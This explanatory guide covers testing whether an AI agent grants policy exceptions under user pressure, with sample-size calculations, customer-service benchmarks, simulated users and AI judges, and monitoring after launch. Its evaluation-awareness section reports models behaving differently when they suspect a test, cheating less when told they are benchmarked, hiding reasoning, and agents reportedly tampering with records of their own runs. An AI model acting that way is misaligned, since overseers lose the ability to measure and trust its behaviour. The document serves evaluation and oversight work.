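Suppose the agent grants 30% of plain requests and 45% of pressed ones. Testers usually want enough cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two grant rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average, the number of independent cases in each arm, meaning each version of the test, is about

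$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $\bar{p}$ is 0.375, so the top of the fraction is about 3.65 and the bottom is 0.0225. Farid needs about 163 cases per arm, or 326 conversations. Even then, if he observed 30% and 45%, the true effect could plausibly be between about 5 and 25 points. To distinguish 30% from 35%, he would need about 1,377 cases per arm, so a test with 163 per arm that finds no clear difference doesn't show that pressure has no effect.

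These figures assume that the cases are independent. If Farid writes one story about a conference deadline and changes the names and dates to make five cases, he learns less than he would from five different stories. A cautious correction multiplies the number of cases by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of cases per scenario and $\rho$ measures how closely the pressure effects within a scenario resemble one another, from 0 for no more than in unrelated cases to 1 for identical effects. With five cases per scenario and $\rho = 0.2$, the multiplier is 1.8, and Farid needs about 294 cases per arm. Running one scenario hundreds of times would measure the agent's response to that scenario precisely and reveal little about the others.

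Using the same case in both arms can reduce the number of cases needed, because differences between easy and hard cases cancel out. Suppose pressure turns a refusal into a grant in 20% of cases and a grant into a refusal in 5%. The effect is still 15 points, but about 85 independent pairs would be enough. Farid won't know these percentages in advance, so he should plan for the larger number or run a small trial first.

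He should also decide beforehand which comparison matters most. If he tests six kinds of pressure separately at a 5% threshold and none has any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, assuming the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by six would bring that chance below 5%, but he would need more cases to detect an effect of the same size.

### Customer-service benchmarks

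The best-known tests of whether agents follow a policy imitate customer service. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools for changing orders or bookings. Software then compares the final database with the correct one. This is a strong way to score an agent because how politely it refuses a request doesn't affect its score.

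Yao and colleagues also introduced a reliability measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of $k$ attempts. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Pass^k is stricter than agreement between runs, because an agent that makes the same mistake every time has perfect agreement but scores zero.

A successor, τ²-bench, added telephone support, where customers must also carry out some steps themselves. Each task in its airline, retail and telecom sets requires the agent either to refuse or to make a correct change, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026), so an agent that refuses everyone fails here too. Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, has since released τ³-bench, which includes voice calls and messy collections of company documents.

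The answers that benchmarks treat as correct have sometimes been wrong. *J-tau* (2026) reports that τ-bench still contained tasks that were impossible or had no single right outcome, and that its way of combining scores overestimated some models. τ³-bench includes corrections from its users. Princeton's *Benchmark* uses a cleaned set of the airline tasks and rates agents on consistency, predictability, robustness and safety as well as accuracy.

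These benchmarks are useful for checking that an agent can follow rules, but they omit most of what makes it difficult for one agent to serve many users. The agent serves one customer at a time, and a refund to one takes nothing from the next. The policy is also right by definition. As *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, τ-bench counts any departure from it as an error, so the benchmark can't distinguish a justified exception from favouritism. Muses-Bench includes competing users, but it tests whether the agent obeys stated priorities.

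Some newer benchmarks vary how customers behave. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) explains that τ-trait extends τ-bench with customers who differ in traits such as impatience, and *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait as a test of robustness, personalisation and fairness. Comparing an agent's success with patient and impatient customers is close to a paired-request test. But a lower success rate with impatient customers wouldn't show that the agent is more lenient with them, because it could fail either by giving in to them or by losing track of what they want.

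*EIBench* (2026) scores the customer's emotional state. In one case, a customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, past the 14-day limit, and threatens to leave bad reviews. A model that repeated the rule left the customer angrier. A model trained on the benchmark acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was wrong and offered a solution within the policy, which the customer accepted. The second model handled the conversation better, but the customer's mood, like a count of complaints, makes a poor main score and should only supplement the six measures.

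### The closest existing test

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing whether a customer's manner changes the outcome. They built 40 cases from ambiguous passages in Amazon's returns policy, such as what counts as "unused", and gave each case to ten invented customers with different personalities. Each case had the same reasonable outcomes for every customer. Four models each handled all 400 combinations, producing 1,600 conversations.

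The researchers scored how well each result served the customer's goals and subtracted a score for the company's interests. More extraverted customers (correlation 0.077) and more neurotic ones (0.109) did slightly better on this measure, and more agreeable ones (−0.054) did slightly worse. Each trait accounted for about 1% of the variation at most.

Even this small effect is uncertain. The reported significance levels fit a calculation that treats all 1,600 conversations as independent, although they involve only ten customers. These customers also differed in age, income, purchase history and way of speaking, so something other than neuroticism may explain why the neurotic ones did better. Farid would avoid this second problem by keeping Ana the same and making her message calm in one version and anxious in the other.

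Two other results are more solid. Agents told to be very helpful refused significantly less often than agents told to be direct, so one adjective in an operator's prompt can change how lenient an agent is. Repeated runs of the same case also often ended differently. Of seven possible outcomes, two runs reached the same one 69.5% of the time with GPT-4.1 but only 28.6% with GPT-OSS-120B. These models are no longer current, and the cases were deliberately ambiguous, so a newer agent with clearer rules should do better.

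### Simulated users and AI judges

Conducting hundreds of long conversations would take people too much time, so testers usually have a language model play the user. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that such simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. In a paired test, the greatest danger is that the simulated Ana invents a reason in the pressed version. If she mentions that her funding depends on the result, the two versions no longer contain the same facts.

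Fixed scripts prevent this, but they can't react to what the agent says. Farid could script the user's first few messages and then let a model continue from a list of permitted facts. He should discard any conversation in which the model goes beyond the list, and report how many he discarded from each arm. He should also ask a few colleagues to press the agent themselves, since they may try approaches a model wouldn't.

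AI judges need checking too. Borkakoty and colleagues compared their judge with people on 25 conversations. Its scores were within one point of the people's agreed score on 84% of ratings, but were generous by a third of a point on average. It correctly identified which of the seven outcomes the agent had reached only 56% of the time. A tester should therefore take the outcome from the calendar or budget and use an AI judge only for what records can't show, such as whether the agent hinted at a future favour.

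Li and Shi used two judge models and a simple program that searched for leaked facts. On each of 60 conversations, three judges agreed about whether the agent had failed. But the answers in these conversations were obvious, so this is weak evidence that the judges would agree on borderline ones.

As a safeguard, they rejected any run in which the agent never replied, because a technical failure can look like a firm refusal. In Farid's test, a crash during a long conversation in which a user presses the agent would otherwise lower the grant rate and make the agent seem more resistant than it is. He should also remove the pressing messages before a judge reads the agent's replies, in case they sway the judge too.

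### When the agent suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

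Anthropic reported signs that test awareness had shaped one of the model's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's objective substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong objective made them substantially worse.

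A small experiment seems to conflict with this finding. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour" cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The author calls the work very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, because the line announces a test and also hints at what it measures.

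For Farid, the agent's guess about the test's purpose therefore matters more than its suspicion that it is being tested. If it is equally suspicious in both versions, part of the effect of that suspicion may cancel out when he subtracts one grant rate from the other. But six increasingly desperate messages about the same 9 hours look much more like a test of firmness than one plain request. The agent may then resist harder than it would with the real Ana, and the measured effect of pressure would be too small.

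He can reduce this risk by mixing the test cases with ordinary work and by adapting members' real messages, with their permission. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a similar approach that starts from past conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI notes that outside evaluators usually can't get such data, but an operator already has the agent's past requests in its own log. Farid could also run part of the test with an added line stating the test's purpose. If the pressure effect shrinks, the agent can resist pressure when told it is being tested, and he should trust the original result less.

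Reading the agent's written reasoning isn't enough to tell whether pressure changed the outcome. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working. For earlier models, the figure was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this could also take account of Ana's tone without mentioning it. According to the same report, OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their own runs, so ordinary software should keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

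### Checks while the agent is working

A test before launch can't cover everything that happens afterwards. An agent with a memory may learn the wrong lesson from its own decisions. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists examples from customer service, such as treating one full refund as a precedent for cases the policy excludes, or seeing aggressive public complaints as a normal way to get results. Farid should therefore repeat the paired test after launch with a copy of the agent's current memory, and again whenever the model or its instructions change.

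He can also count what happens in real use. Suppose these are the group's requests for exceptions over three months.

| Member | Requests | Messages | Grants | Requests per grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Chloe | 6 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Dev | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The agent grants half of each user's requests, but Ana receives 10 of the 16 grants because she asks more often. This may be fair, since she may have more problems than the others. But if Ben writes only when he has an excellent case and Ana writes whenever she wants more, equal grant rates mean the agent is too strict with Ben or too lenient with Ana. Farid can check by reading some of the requests, including the random sample of grants and refusals he already reviews each month.

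A more specific warning sign is a grant that follows a refusal with no new fact in the log. The policy forbids these grants unless the member showed that the agent had made a mistake, and they are easy to count. If Ana has seven and nobody else has any, Farid can conclude that something is wrong without a statistical test.

### Estimating need among people who don't ask

Eve's row is the hardest to interpret, since a zero can mean she needed nothing or never asked. Cities have the same difficulty with complaints. A neighbourhood that reports few fallen trees may have few fallen trees or few people who report them.

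Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to separate the two by using duplicate reports. The first report proves that the problem exists. The speed at which other people then report the same problem indicates how readily that neighbourhood reports things. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate $\lambda$, the best estimate is

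$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\text{number of reports after the first}}{\text{days of observation after the first}}$$

and the average wait between a problem's start and its first report is $1/\lambda$. Suppose a city follows ten fallen trees in each of two neighbourhoods for ten days after the first report, which makes 100 days of observation in each. One neighbourhood sends 50 further reports and the other sends 10. The rates are 0.5 and 0.1 a day, so a fallen tree waits about 2 days for its first report in one neighbourhood and about 10 in the other. The city never had to know when the trees fell.

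The calculated rate can be wrong if the observation period ends at a badly chosen moment. For example, ending it just before the second report would always give a rate of zero. Liu and colleagues ended it when the city inspected or repaired the problem, or after a fixed time. They also removed repeat reports by the same person, because one persistent caller would otherwise make a whole neighbourhood look responsive.

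They applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York City between 2017 and 2020, allowing for how serious each problem was. They estimated that a typical hazardous tree was first reported after about 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. Neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster, and differences in population density didn't explain this.

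Slow reporting was only part of the inequality. The city typically dealt with the most dangerous problems in Manhattan within 2 days of their start, but within 14 days in Queens, where inspections and repairs also took longer. People in the Bronx reported such problems quickly but the city was slow to resolve them, so encouraging more complaints there would not have addressed the main cause of delay.

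The method is promising for a large organisation where many people share equipment and report faults to the agent. The operator can compare how quickly different departments report the same faults, and inspect more often where reports come slowly. It wouldn't work well in Farid's group, where five colleagues talk to one another and one may not report a fault because another already has.

It also doesn't work for private needs. Liu and colleagues give the example of bed bugs in a flat, which strangers don't see and can't report. Dev's shortage of hours is another private need. A department that is slow to report broken machines might also be slow to ask for exceptions, but that is a guess until someone checks.

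For private needs, the operator can ask a random sample of the people who never make requests whether they had any. Suppose 100 of an agent's 400 users made no requests this year. The operator contacts 30 of them and learns that 9 had a problem that would have justified an exception. That suggests about 30 such people among the 100, though the true number could be anywhere from about 15 to 45. The sample has to be random because an open invitation would mostly attract people who are already comfortable asking. In a group of five, Farid can talk to Eve directly.

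The research group could commit itself to these checks in its policy:

Farid runs a paired-request test on a copy of the group's records before the agent starts work and after any change to its model or instructions. He repeats it every three months with the agent's current memory. The test includes plain and pressed requests, each with and without a new relevant fact, and cases in which an absent member has a claim. Farid chooses the cases, the main comparison and the largest acceptable pressure effect in advance, and posts all six measures. The agent cannot edit the software that records every request, grant, refusal and reason. Each month Farid counts grants per member, requests per grant, and grants that followed a refusal without a new fact. Every three months he asks members who made no requests whether they needed anything.
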